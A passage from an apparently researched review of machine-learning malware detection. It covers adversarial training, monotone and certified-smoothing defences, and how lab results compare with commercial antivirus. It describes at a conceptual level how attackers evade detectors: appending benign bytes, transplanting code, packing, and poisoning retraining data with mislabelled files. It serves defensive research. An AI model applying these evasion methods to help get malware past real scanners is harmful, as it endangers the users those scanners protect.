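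Drift can also inflate evasion rates, because new malware that a detector classifies with low confidence scores close to the threshold. Pierazzi and colleagues avoided this by splitting their data at random, but that made their clean detection rates less realistic. Herzog and colleagues kept their data in chronological order and attacked only the malware that each updated detector had just caught, so they could report the loss from drift in F1 and the loss from the attack in the evasion rate.

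## Does training on transformed malware make a classifier robust?

Adversarial training means training a classifier on correctly labeled malware transformed to fool it. It usually works well against the attack that produced the training examples. It may help a lot or not at all against other attacks, and the classifier may catch less unaltered malware afterwards.

Researchers borrowed the idea of training on transformed samples, called adversarial training, from image recognition. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defences against twelve attacks and reports that adversarial training worked well for malware, but most other defences adapted from image classification did not.

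### Training against the worst version

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights $\theta$ to reduce its loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Adversarial training also counts the loss on the worst version of each program that an attacker could make:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(z,y)} \Big[(1-\lambda)\,L\big(f_\theta(\Phi(z)),y\big) + \lambda \max_{z' \in \Omega(z)} L\big(f_\theta(\Phi(z')),y\big)\Big]$$

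Here $z$ is a program, $y$ its correct label, and $\Omega(z)$ the set of changed versions an attacker can make, as before. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the version that fools the model most, and in the outer minimum, the defender looks for weights that do well even on that version. The number $\lambda$ controls how much the altered programs count, and researchers often set it to 0.5.

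Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a malicious file a 90% probability of being malware, but only 20% after the most damaging change. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The two losses are then 0.11 and 1.61, which average 0.86. Other weights might give probabilities of 85% and 70%, with an average loss of 0.26. Adversarial training moves the model toward the second set of weights because their average loss is lower, although they do slightly worse on the original file.

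The search has to continue during training because a version that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018), an early use of this min–max approach on malware, notes that previous studies had only retrained detectors on evasive examples. No attack can try every version in $\Omega(z)$, so the classifier is trained on the worst version that a particular attack finds, with no guarantee against a better attack.

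### What it costs to build the examples

Making a single training example requires disassembling a file, finding changes that preserve its behaviour, and working out which of them mislead the model. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) started from an attack that took an average of 4,424 seconds per file. One pass through their training data required 220,000 altered files, which would have taken about 31 years to make one at a time.

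They stopped each attack after at most ten rounds instead of 200, since most of an attack's effect comes from the first few rounds. They also fixed slow parts of the code, which cut the time for five rounds from 2,116 seconds to 132, and spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes. A pass then took between one and ten days.

Lucas and colleagues adversarially trained MalConv, which had previously detected 96% of the malware in the test set at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The full dataset had 278,316 Windows files. They trained the model against three attacks: one replaces instructions with equivalents, one moves code and fills the gap with do-nothing instructions, and one appends bytes to the end of the file. The first two are the components of *Malware Makeover*. They then tested the retrained model on 100 unpacked malicious files that the original model had confidently detected.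 Each attack had full access to the retrained model and ran for up to 200 rounds.

Training on the same kinds of change made at random, a simpler method, hardly helped. Training on randomly moved code lowered the evasion rate of the code-moving attack from 90% to 78%, while training on code moved to mislead the model lowered it to 13%. Training on random instruction replacements gave no protection. A model apparently has to train on changes that exploit its current mistakes, so training on ordinary obfuscated files may do little against an attacker who chooses changes to mislead the model.

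Training on files from even a short attack reduced evasion. One round of the code-moving attack took 28 seconds per file, and training on the transformed files cut evasion to 30%. Ten rounds took 101 seconds, and training on those files cut evasion to 9%.

Training on files with larger changes could make the model worse. When the training examples included files with up to 5% appended bytes, the model's detection of unaltered malware fell from 96% to 17% at the same false-positive rate. The appending attack also succeeded more often than before, because the detection threshold was now easier to get under. Limiting the additions to 1% during training avoided these problems and still gave some protection when the attacker added 5%.

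Some loss of detection may be acceptable, given the alternatives. Lucas and colleagues tested one alternative, which hides a random quarter of a file's executable bytes before classification. Attacks that move code still evaded detection 65% of the time, down from 86%, and detection of unaltered malware fell from 96% to 56%.

### How far the protection extends to other attacks

A follow-up by Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024), *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, compares the most robust model from each kind of training. The table gives evasion rates for the three attacks at 0.1% false positives. The rates for moved code and appended bytes are averages over three limits on file growth. The hours are total processor time, and the figure for training on real attacks is the researchers' estimate.

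| Extra training examples | Replacing instructions | Moving code | Appending bytes | Unaltered malware detected | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 90% | 83% | 96% | – |
| Replaced instructions | 7% | 74% | 86% | 96% | 8,189 |
| Moved code | 13% | 8% | 54% | 93% | 2,806 |
| Appended bytes | 19% | 65% | 35% | 87% | 139 |
| All three | 13% | 14% | 21% | 91% | 4,156 |
| Greedy | 30% | 68% | 61% | 76% | 56 |
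| GreedyBlock | 10% | 10% | 13% | 96% | 258 |

Training on programs with replaced instructions took the most resources and gave almost no protection against appended bytes. Training on programs with moved code helped against all three attacks. The 2023 paper suggests this is because moving code edits a program much as replacing instructions does, and also adds bytes chosen to mislead the model, as the appending attack does.

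The model trained on all three attacks did reasonably well against each of them, but lost five points of detection. The table includes no attack that was new to this model, so we can't tell from its results how it would do against GAMMA's benign sections or MalGuise's control-flow changes.

### Do the training examples have to run?

The last two rows of the table come from greedy training, which takes much less work. It finds the bytes that most influence a file's score and replaces them with misleading ones. The result is no longer a valid program, but the defender, unlike an attacker, only needs it to be useful for training. This avoids the work of preserving the program's behaviour.

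Greedy training didn't work very well, and it reduced detection by 20 points. GreedyBlock instead puts the misleading bytes into one to five continuous blocks, as a real attack would, and alters only one file in each training batch rather than half the files. It also switches off random parts of the input and the network during training, so the model can't rely on a handful of bytes.

The best GreedyBlock model withstood the attacks better overall than the model trained on all three. Its highest evasion rate in any attack setting was 17%, compared with 33% for the other model, and its detection rate did not drop. It also took about a sixteenth of the processor time.

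That comparison is somewhat too favorable. Lucas and colleagues trained 375 models with different settings and chose the most robust one using the same 100 malicious files as the table, so it would probably do a little worse on other malware. The 258 hours also exclude the other 374 models and the attacks on all of them, which took several months. The researchers propose shortening this search by predicting a model's robustness from measurements that take less computation, such as how often the fast appending attack succeeds. This cut the computation needed to find the most robust model by about 50% to 80%.

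So examples that don't run can sometimes replace real ones in training. In *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2023) tested this more broadly, on text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. Unrealistic examples protected models as well as realistic ones on some tasks, but gave only limited improvement on others.

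Li and colleagues report a case in which such training failed. They tested AdvDA, the image-based Windows detector from the discussion of robustness scores, which adapts to concept drift. Each month they trained it on a fixed set of older files plus 500 newly labelled ones, then tested it on the next month's malware. They did this for five months of 2024 with nine versions of the detector: the undefended one, six trained on PGD's altered images, which need not match any working program, and two trained on files altered by MalGuise.

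The table shows five of the nine versions. Its two PGD versions altered both the older and the newer training files. Rates are averages over the five months and over false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The PGD column is for the stronger of two PGD attacks.

| Extra training examples | Evasion by PGD | Evasion by MalGuise | Unaltered malware detected | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
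| PGD, small changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| PGD, larger changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, newer files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, older and newer files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Neither kind of training protected against the other attack. The small differences in the MalGuise column between the undefended detector and the PGD versions are well within month-to-month variation. Even within PGD, the version trained on small changes let through 3.2% of images with small changes but 75.9% of those with larger ones.

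The undefended detector already resisted MalGuise fairly well, so a researcher who tested only the MalGuise-trained versions could easily overestimate the benefit of training. Still, training on altered versions of the newer malware reduced evasion by more than half with almost no loss of detection. Adding altered versions of the older malware was a poor tradeoff because it reduced evasion by another two points but detection by nearly 39.

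Li and colleagues think this happened because MalGuise's changes are specific to each file, so the altered older files resembled neither the original older malware nor the new malware. Their method also replaced the originals with the altered files. In the MalConv experiments, half of each training batch consisted of unaltered files, which may have prevented such a collapse.

GreedyBlock's broken files helped when PGD's altered images didn't, perhaps because GreedyBlock changes a few continuous stretches of a file, much as the real attacks do. MalGuise, for example, changes only a few places, whereas PGD changes pixels all over the image. Whether an example runs may matter less than whether it changes the model's input as a real attack would.

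*Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) alters a detector's internal representations of files rather than the files themselves. The method is for new malware campaigns, when a defender may have too few samples to produce many variants. It shifts a trained detector's representations of benign files in the direction that distinguishes malware and uses the results as extra malicious examples. Rullo reports better detection of unseen variants and of adversarially altered malware.

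### Attacking the retrained classifier again

If a defender retrains a classifier on one batch of evasive files, the attacker can look for new ones. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeating this cycle. They describe the cycle as bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another, as in the min–max formula.

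The researchers trained a separate random forest on EMBER features for each of three malware families. They attacked each classifier with MAB-Malware and retrained it on the evasive files. In the repeated version, they attacked the retrained classifier, added the new evasive files to all the earlier ones, and retrained again until the attack found almost no evasive files. This took three to five rounds.

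| Malware family | Evasion before | After one retraining | After repeated retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

One retraining was nearly enough for Mokes but barely helped with DCRat. The attack produced 155 evasive DCRat files in each of three rounds before the classifier withstood it. A defender who stopped after the first retraining could have had perfect results on the files collected so far but very little protection against new files from the same attack.

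The final figures are less certain because Jurečková and colleagues used only 250 malicious and 250 benign files per family, and the percentages are consistent with test sets of about 50 malicious files each. If none of 50 files evades detection, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 6%. The researchers also report that the attacker's average number of queries for Strab rose from 31 to 3,118, but an evasion rate of 1.9% in a set that small means one file, so the 3,118 average comes from a single success.

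False positives are even harder to judge, because around 50 benign files per family are too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.1% from one of 2%. The final classifiers' precision on unaltered files was 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00, which corresponds to roughly one false alarm across all three test sets. The researchers chose these families because MAB-Malware had done well against them, and they tested the classifiers only with MAB-Malware. The "near-total immunity" described in the paper therefore applies to one attack on three small datasets.

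### Learning an attack in order to defend against it

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, ran a much larger test on Android, with 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malware. Their attack, like the code transplantation of Pierazzi and colleagues, adds fragments of benign apps to malware. It trains an agent by reinforcement learning to decide which fragment to add next and when to submit the app to the detector, instead of starting a new search for each app.

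The agent can train on a substitute model and then attack a different detector that returns only verdicts. Across 1,764 combinations of substitute and target, it evaded detection within 20 queries 78.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier attack.

To harden the classifier, the researchers gave the agent full knowledge of it. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new agent against the current classifier, collected every evasive version it found during training, and retrained the classifier on those versions. They could collect so many examples because they had calculated in advance which features each fragment adds, so they didn't need to build an app for every step. The results therefore depend on those calculations being right.

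They hardened seven classifiers this way. For comparison, they also hardened the same seven with the greedy attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, which picks the fragments that lower the score most.

| Classifiers hardened with | Evasion by REPLICANT | Evasion by the greedy attack | F1 in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% | 74.8% |
| Greedy attack | 62.4% | 35.6% | 77.3% |

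Without hardening, the average F1 was 80.4%, and in a separate test the full-knowledge agent evaded detection 99.9% of the time. The drop in F1 to 74.8% could come from missed malware or false alarms.

Hardening a classifier with REPLICANT protected it better, even against the greedy attack, than hardening it with the greedy attack itself. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the variety of fragment combinations used in hardening. The greedy attack keeps choosing from a small group of fragments, so the classifier learns to treat those and little else as signs of malware. REPLICANT's agent tries many different combinations while it is still learning.

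The averages hide some failures, though. The greedy attack still evaded one classifier, HCC, 51.2% of the time after it was hardened with REPLICANT, compared with 10.1% for DREBIN's linear model. Both attacks also used the same fragments, so the results show transfer only to a new way of choosing among familiar changes.

### New malware and new fragments

A hardened classifier still needs updates to detect new malware, and those updates can undo the hardening. McFadden and colleagues followed their classifiers over three years and updated some of them with 400 newly labelled apps per month.

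| Treatment | F1 over three years | Evasion by REPLICANT, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No updates or hardening | 26.7% | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8% | 98.2% |
| Hardening once | 29.5% | 0.1% |
| Hardening once, then monthly updates | 47.9% | 19.4% |
| Hardening once, then updates with newly attacked malware | 49.0% | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates restored accuracy but lost some robustness. Adding one round of attacks to each update preserved nearly all of both. However, the attacking agents in this test were never retrained against the updated classifiers. An attacker who kept learning would probably achieve an evasion rate above 0.6%. In the previous test, the evasion rate after hardening was 9.9%, not 0.1%.

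In the hardest test, McFadden and colleagues hardened the classifiers using only half of the benign code fragments that REPLICANT could copy into malware. After 15 rounds of training, REPLICANT evaded the classifiers 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, and 91.3% of the time when it could use all the fragments. Fragments left out of training were enough to defeat the classifiers, even though the kind of transformation had not changed.

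There is so much benign Android code that a defender can't collect every fragment in advance. This makes the result more worrying for practical use than the failure of PGD training against MalGuise, where the two attacks had little in common. Hardening with the greedy attack left the classifiers even more vulnerable, at 96.1%.

Other evidence is also mixed. Fine-tuning against PhantomCall helped one classifier far more than it helped two others. Rullo cites work by Zainab and colleagues in which adversarial training helped in some cases but didn't consistently protect against varied attacks.

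Adversarial training is useful when a defender knows which transformations to expect and has the resources to attack the classifier again after each update. The measured robustness applies only to those transformations, with the same limits on the size of the changes and the same pool of code for the attacker to draw on. Protection against other attacks must be tested separately for each one, using examples that were not used in training.

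## What robustness can be guaranteed by a classifier's design?

Unlike adversarial training, some designs guarantee limits on what any attacker can do, even one who knows the whole model and has unlimited computing power. The invariance argument for call graphs gives such a guarantee, but only against edits that leave the features unchanged. Other designs limit the effect of edits that do change the features, either by ruling out evasion by additions or by tolerating a small number of changes of any kind.

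### Spreading the weight evenly

Ordinary DREBIN gives a few features very large weights, so an attacker can lower an app's score a lot by changing only those. Demontis and colleagues designed Sec-SVM to prevent this. It is DREBIN with an upper and a lower limit on every weight, and training looks for the best weights within those limits. If an attacker changes $K$ features, the score can fall by at most $K$ times the largest weight:

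$$f(x) - f(x') \le K \max_j |w_j|$$

The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in ordinary DREBIN and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. If an app scores 2.2 above the threshold, one change might evade ordinary DREBIN, while evading Sec-SVM would take at least five. But smaller weights can also bring apps closer to the threshold, so the formula alone doesn't show how much harder Sec-SVM is to evade.

Demontis and colleagues tested this with an attacker who had full knowledge of each model. They trained on 30,000 apps, kept the 10,000 most informative features, and set the false-positive rate at 1%. Changing two features reduced ordinary DREBIN's detection rate to 60%, while reducing Sec-SVM's to the same level took fifteen changes. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the alternatives.

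They also ran about 1,500 malicious apps through the commercial obfuscator DexGuard in seven ways, including renaming, reflection and encryption of whole classes. No classifier's detection rate fell below 90% at 1% false positives. Sec-SVM did well, but this isn't strong evidence for its design, because ordinary DREBIN passed the same test. Like the open-source obfuscators, DexGuard left most of DREBIN's features intact. Some of the apps were also in the collection that supplied the training data, so the models may have trained on the unobfuscated versions.

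The limit on weights protects a classifier only if changing many features is difficult. Pierazzi and colleagues evaded Sec-SVM by transplanting benign code that added many features at once. Demontis and colleagues found that with enough changes, a malicious app's feature vector becomes almost the same as a benign one's, so no learning algorithm can separate them.

### Making additions useless

Attackers mostly add things to malware, since removing them may break it. A classifier is monotone if raising a feature's value can never lower its score. Suppose that it flags a malicious program with features $x$, and the attacker's additions produce $x'$. Additions raise some features and lower none, so

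$$x' \ge x \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') \ge f(x) \ge t$$

where $t$ is the detection threshold. The altered program is therefore still flagged, however much the attacker adds. For a model like DREBIN, which sums weights, it is enough to forbid negative weights. In the earlier invented example, the request for wifi hardware would have a weight of 0 instead of −0.2, so adding it to an app would achieve nothing.

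In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues applied this idea to MalConv and to a simpler model that checks which six-byte sequences occur in a file. After each training step, they set any negative weights to zero. Features typical of benign files could still influence the threshold set during training, but could no longer lower a file's score.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, used boosted trees and gave more attention to the features. They assessed how easily an attacker could change each of the 13 groups of features in an earlier detector, and kept features that are hard to change or easy to change in only one direction. For instance, ransomware can easily open extra files but can't avoid opening the files it encrypts.

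Some features had to be redefined to fit. An attacker can remove a trusted company's digital signature but can't easily obtain one, so the feature is 1 when the signature is missing. Switching packers is easy, so a single feature for the use of any packer replaced the separate features for each one. Network addresses and header metadata were left out because attackers can change them freely. About half of the original 200,000 features remained.

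The table shows the drawbacks of monotonicity and the evasion it prevented. The first two models are from Fleshman et al., and the third is from Incer et al. The evasion rates are for attacks that only add content.

| Model | Malware detected, ordinary | Malware detected, monotone | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 97.2% | 88.8% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Six-byte sequences | 98.7% | 88.5% | 100% | 0% |
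| Boosted trees | 74.6% | 61.9% | not tested | 0% by proof, for the permitted changes |

Adding the 41 most benign byte sequences was enough to get every file past the ordinary version of the second model, but the monotone version gave those sequences no weight.

The loss of about 8 to 13 percentage points in detection is substantial, and it may be larger where false positives must be rare. The accuracy and precision that Fleshman and colleagues report imply false-positive rates of very roughly 7% to 10%, far too high for most scanners. Incer and colleagues tested at a false-positive rate of about 1%, on programs newer than the training data, but their ordinary model had twice as many features as the monotone one. Their 12.7-point loss therefore reflects both the monotone constraint and the removal of features.

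To recover most of this loss, they flagged a file if either the monotone or the ordinary model did. One pair detected 72.9% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1.1%, close to the ordinary model's average. The monotone model alone detected 55.9%, and no permitted change could hide those files from it. The other 17% might still evade detection, because only the ordinary model caught them. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) tried to recover accuracy by relaxing the constraint, which gives up the full guarantee.

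### Where monotone classifiers can still fail

Fleshman and colleagues traced MalConv's 0.6% failure rate, which should have been zero, to the special value that MalConv uses to pad short files. The malicious training files were smaller on average than the benign ones, so the network had learned to raise the malware score slightly for padding. When the attacker appended a section, it replaced some of the padding and the score fell. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. Fleshman and colleagues suggest forcing the padding to have no effect on the score.

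Non-negative weights may not be enough to protect a classifier from appended content. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that other researchers evaded non-negative MalConv this way, and attributes the evasion to the layer that turns each byte into eight learned numbers. Replacing padding with another byte can raise some of these numbers and lower others, so adding to a file doesn't necessarily increase its features. *Mal2GCN* applies non-negative weights to a graph network instead, and claims a guarantee against benign-looking code that an attacker appends or inserts into the malware's functions.

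Even without its negative weight for subtraction, the toy classifier from the discussion of rewriting would be vulnerable to added do-nothing instructions, because they would dilute the share of xor instructions. If it counted xor instructions instead of measuring their share, these additions would have no effect. A design that averages over a program's contents can't guarantee robustness to added instructions unless it has some other protection against dilution.

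Counting instructions doesn't stop an attacker from replacing them, though. If the score were the number of xor instructions minus one, replacing one of the example's two xor instructions with an equivalent subtraction would still lower the score to zero. Packing can also hide malicious features from a static tool, and Fleshman and colleagues left packing to dynamic analysis. Microsoft, which credits Incer and colleagues with proposing the method for malware, also says that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade a monotone model.

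How hard it is to remove a feature depends on the feature. Incer and colleagues argue that removing an imported function or a file operation may break the malware, but they acknowledge that an attacker could probably find another way to do the same job. Many of their features came from running programs in a sandbox, so malware that recognised the sandbox and did nothing could remove many features at once.

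The same idea works for a classifier that monitors a running program. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) proposes models in which each new line in the execution log can only raise the probability that a program is malicious. Later activity that looks harmless can't lower that probability, so the detector can flag a program before it finishes.

### Voting on chunks of a file

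Smoothing gives a limited guarantee against replacement too. A smoothed classifier classifies many partial or altered copies of a file and takes a vote. If an attacker's change can affect only a few of the votes, it can't overturn a large enough majority.

In the simplest version, the classifier cuts the file into chunks of equal size, classifies each one separately, and takes the majority vote. Suppose a file of 120,000 bytes is cut into 12 chunks of 10,000 bytes, and the vote is nine to three for malicious. An attacker then overwrites a continuous stretch of bytes, known as a patch, that touches two chunks. In the worst case, both chunks change from malicious to benign, but the vote is still seven to five for malicious, so the verdict stays the same whatever the attacker writes in the patch.

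With $n_m$ malicious votes and $n_b$ benign ones, a change that touches $k$ chunks can't alter a malicious verdict if

$$n_m - k > n_b + k$$

Here the left side exceeds the right for $k = 2$, while $k = 3$ could produce a tie. A patch of up to 10,001 bytes touches at most two chunks, so the certificate covers any one such patch. It doesn't cover three single-byte edits in three different chunks. Those edits might not change three votes, but the certificate counts every chunk the attacker touches as a changed vote.

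The patch certificate doesn't cover appended content, which adds new votes instead of changing existing ones. If the attacker appends seven chunks that look benign, the benign votes rise from three to ten and outnumber the nine malicious votes.

The vote can support a separate certificate for appended content. If the original file ends exactly at the end of a chunk, adding $a$ chunks can't change the verdict as long as

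$$n_m > n_b + a$$

In the example, the file's classification can withstand five added chunks, or 50,000 bytes. An insertion in the middle is harder to handle because it can shift every later byte relative to the chunk boundaries, altering all the remaining chunks. A rule that flagged any file with at least five malicious chunks would withstand unlimited appending, but large benign files would be more likely to trigger it.

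Researchers call this approach de-randomised smoothing because it classifies every chunk instead of a random sample, which also makes the certificate exact. Saha and colleagues used it in DRSM to certify a malware detector against patches. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) derives certificates for patches and for insertions, including content added at the end of a file.

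Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, object that a single patch is a poor model of real evasion, because many published attacks make changes that it doesn't cover. This criticism is fair for the patch certificate, but less so for one that also covers insertions. Even then, the majority has to be large to withstand an attack like GAMMA, which added about 1.2 million bytes of benign content per file to evade EMBER's trees. That would be 120 new chunks in the example.

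### Deleting bytes at random

Huang and colleagues' method covers edits anywhere in a file. It makes many copies of the file, deletes each byte of each copy independently with probability $p$, classifies what is left of each copy with MalConv, and takes a vote of the results. MalConv is also trained on files with random deletions so that it can classify files with missing bytes.

Suppose that an attacker overwrites $r$ bytes. With probability $p^r$, the deletions remove every one of them, and what is left is the same as if the attacker had done nothing. Only the other copies can vote differently. If a share $\mu$ of the original file's copies vote malicious, then at least $\mu - (1 - p^r)$ of the altered file's copies do too. The verdict is safe as long as this is at least one half, so the largest safe number of edits is

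$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(3/2 - \mu)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit on edit distance, which they call the certified radius, holds for any mixture of overwritten, inserted and deleted bytes. If the method deletes 99.5% of the bytes and 90% of the copies are classified as malicious, the radius is 101 bytes. If all the copies are, it is 138 bytes, the maximum at that deletion rate.

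No one can test every possible set of deletions, so the researchers used 1,000 copies with random deletions to choose the verdict and 4,000 more to estimate a lower limit for $\mu$. The certificate therefore holds with 95% probability. Checking every file within 128 edits would take more than $10^{308}$ queries.

The next table gives the results on 13,904 test files, about half of them malicious.

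| Bytes deleted from each copy | Accuracy without an attack | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

Certified accuracy is the share of test files that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. It counts only correct classifications because a model can also certify wrong ones. With 99.5% of bytes deleted, certified accuracy was 91% at a radius of 128 bytes.

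Surprisingly, MalConv still works when each copy of a file keeps only half a per cent of its bytes. Huang and colleagues point out that the copies together cover most of the file, and suggest that signals such as file size and byte frequencies survive the deletions. Those signals have little to do with what a program does, so the detector may be stable partly because it relies on general properties of the files in its dataset.

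The benign files in this test came from a single Windows 7 machine with over 300 software packages, which may have made them easy to recognise. On a larger collection from VirusTotal, deleting 99% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%, and the median certified radius was still only 68 bytes. Testing and certifying the 27,832 VirusTotal files with 97% of bytes deleted took 500 hours, compared with four minutes for ordinary MalConv, though the researchers hadn't optimised their code.

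A defender can increase the radius for malware by requiring fewer votes to flag a file. When 5% of the votes were enough, the median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell from 137 to 10 for benign ones. The researchers adjusted MalConv's own threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 0.5%, and the detector still missed about 7% of malware. A larger radius for malware in exchange for a smaller one for benign files is a good trade for most defenders, since attackers rarely want a benign file to look malicious.

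Huang and colleagues also tried deleting whole instructions instead of bytes. With 99.5% deleted, accuracy was 96.8% and the median radius was 137 instructions or other units, which can cover many more bytes. But this version depends on a disassembler to find the instructions, so an edit that makes the disassembler misread the code after it may count as many changes instead of one.

### How certified sizes compare with real changes

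A radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical file in the first test, but it can still matter for small edits. Huang and colleagues ran a set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of files and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could avoid most of them with edits of that size. The certified radius was also larger than the median change made by two published attacks on file headers.

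Most attacks change far more bytes. The other attacks that Huang and colleagues tested had median changes of tens of kilobytes to several megabytes. The insertion attack in *EXE-Bench* adds 4,096 bytes, about 30 times the median radius of 137, and GAMMA's 1.2 million bytes are nearly 9,000 times that radius. Ordinary obfuscation can also easily exceed it. An engine that replaces 200 instructions does so even if each replacement changes only one byte, and a packer may change almost the whole file.

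A change beyond the certified radius may still fail to evade the detector. Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks without limiting their size, and four of them evaded the smoothed detector less often than they evaded ordinary MalConv. For Lucas and colleagues' code-moving attack, the evasion rate fell by 20 percentage points. This protection is useful, but it was observed in tests and is not proven, and the certified models in *EXE-Bench* often scored below their ordinary versions.

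*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) compares a smoothed classifier with its unsmoothed version on clean and artificially noisy data. This noise is an easier test than an attack because it isn't chosen to mislead the model.

Certificates could fit real transformations better if they counted changes in units other than bytes. Huang and colleagues describe two methods that do this. One, by Chen and colleagues, certifies PDF classifiers against the insertion and deletion of whole branches of a document's structure. The other, by Schuchardt and colleagues, certifies graph classifiers against added and removed edges. The second method could in principle protect a call-graph classifier, but its certificate would have to cover a very large number of edge changes to stop PhantomCall, which sometimes added thousands of functions.

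A certificate could also specify which rewrites are permitted, such as replacing an instruction with an equivalent one, instead of limiting how many. Yuhao Zhang, Aws Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni developed a method like this for text, using rules for changing strings. According to Huang and colleagues, the method is practical only for small sets of rules and works with only one kind of neural network.

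## Do laboratory results carry over to deployed antivirus software?

Laboratory results carry over only in part, because an antivirus product doesn't depend on a single model. In a 2026 test, three commercial engines each caught more than 80% of files altered to evade research classifiers. But attacks aimed directly at a product have been far more successful, and real attackers often succeed with much simpler methods.

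### What a product adds to the model

Most products check signatures first because this is fast. The simplest signature is a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole file that changes completely if one byte changes. Many vendors also hash separate chunks of the file, so a small edit leaves most of the hashes unchanged, as Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations*.

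An emulator imitates a computer in software and runs the start of the program there, where packed code may unpack itself. A reputation check looks up how many computers have the file, how long it has existed and who signed it. Behaviour monitoring follows the program as it runs on the user's computer and can stop it when it starts, say, encrypting documents. In a cloud check, the product sends the file or its hash to the vendor, whose servers can run slower models and compare it with files from other customers.

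The table shows what happens at each layer when someone rewrites a program's code but leaves its behaviour as it was.

| Layer | Effect of the rewriting |
|---|---|
| Hash of the whole file | no longer matches |
| Byte signature | fails if the rewriting changes the bytes it looks for |
| Learned static model | depends on the features, as in the earlier sections |
| Emulation | little effect, unless the program detects the emulator or waits it out |
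| File reputation | the file is now new and unknown, which may count against it |
| Behaviour monitoring | no effect |
| Cloud check | depends on which of these methods the vendor's servers use |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a static model, an emulator and a behaviour monitor catch 50%, 60% and 70% of a set of rewritten malware files. If their misses were independent, $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 6\%$ of the files would get past all three. Real misses tend to coincide, since malware that evades an emulator may also evade other kinds of monitoring. False alarms also add up, so three layers that each flag 0.1% of benign files could together flag almost 0.3%.

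Layers can also depend on one another. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied a large email service that scans attachments in three stages. The service runs a signature check, uses a neural network to identify the file's type, and then sends the file to a scanner for that type. If the network misidentifies a PDF as a Windows program, the file goes to the wrong scanner, which may miss any malware in it.

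The provider had published this network, so the researchers could attack it with full knowledge. Changing 13 bytes evaded it 90% of the time. With the provider's cooperation, they also got altered malware through the whole pipeline, but only as a proof of concept, so the 90% rate applies to the network and not to the whole service. The provider has since deployed a hardened version, which a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes evades only 20% of the time.

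Any evasion rate is temporary because vendors update their software. Once a vendor has a copy of an evasive file, it can send a new signature to every customer. But a vendor that retrains its models on newly collected files has to label them correctly. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, added evasive malware with false labels to a classifier's training data. When these files made up 0.5% of the data, the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

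### Learned models and antivirus products in 2018

In an early comparison, machine-learning models did better than commercial antivirus products. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, tested MalConv and a model based on short byte sequences alongside four commercial products, which they could not name under the licence terms. They avoided products advertised as relying mainly on machine learning and switched off cloud features that might have uploaded their files.

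In one test, Fleshman and colleagues made up to ten random changes to each of 1,000 malicious files, such as renaming a section or appending bytes, without affecting what the program did. Only three of the files evaded the byte-sequence model and 20 evaded MalConv, while between 130 and 783 evaded each antivirus product. Fleshman and colleagues infer that if the products were running the files, it didn't help detection, since the changed files behaved the same as the originals.

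They also packed the test files with a common packer. The letters in the table stand for the four products.

| System | Malware detected, original / packed | Benign files flagged, original / packed |
|---|---|---|
| Byte sequences | 98.7% / 95.0% | 7.9% / 25.2% |
| MalConv | 97.2% / 92.2% | 9.3% / 31.9% |
| A | 99.5% / 60.8% | 5.7% / 3.0% |
| B | 64.9% / 56.5% | 0.6% / 0.7% |
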